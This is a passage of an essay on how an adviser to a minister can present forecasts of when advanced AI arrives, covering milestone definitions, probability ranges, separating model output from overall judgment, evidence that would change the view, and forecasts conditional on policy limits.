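An adviser can state her timeline in a way that works with any of these methods. She should first say which milestone it refers to. Defenders of numbers need a clear milestone to score the forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain when a question's fine print requires less than its headline suggests. People who plan without probabilities also need to know which event their table places in 2028. A measurable milestone may not be the one that matters for planning, so she can give both and say how far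 apart she expects them to be.

She should then give **a distribution or a range**. One of Ord's readers suggested giving three dates, by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely. For the invented forecaster, these are the ends of 2031, 2038 and 2055. For listeners who don't think in distributions, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. People who favour precise credences want the full distribution. Those who favour imprecise credences would want her to add, if true, that she can't justify choosing 42% by 2035 over other figures from 30% to 60%. Yudkowsky's reasons for keeping quiet count against giving any of these figures, though she could still say which side of a threshold she is on.

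If she used a model, she should keep its output separate from her overall view. Suppose her model gives a 55% chance by 2035. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the model is roughly right, and she would say 16% if it weren't. Her overall figure is 2/3 × 55% + 1/3 × 16%, or 42%. Keeping the two figures separate answers Ngo's worry that listeners can't tell which kind of number they are hearing. It also meets part of Yudkowsky's objection to elaborate models, because the minister can see how much of the 42% depends on trusting the model.

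Finally, she should say **what evidence would change her view**, as the two advisers did with the engineering milestone. Defenders of numbers want this because they can score her forecast of the milestone years before 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of well-defined milestones, and robust planners can use such milestones to trigger a review.

If the minister is considering limits on AI, she also needs forecasts with and without them. As RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, a decision-maker who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether her actions would change that chance.
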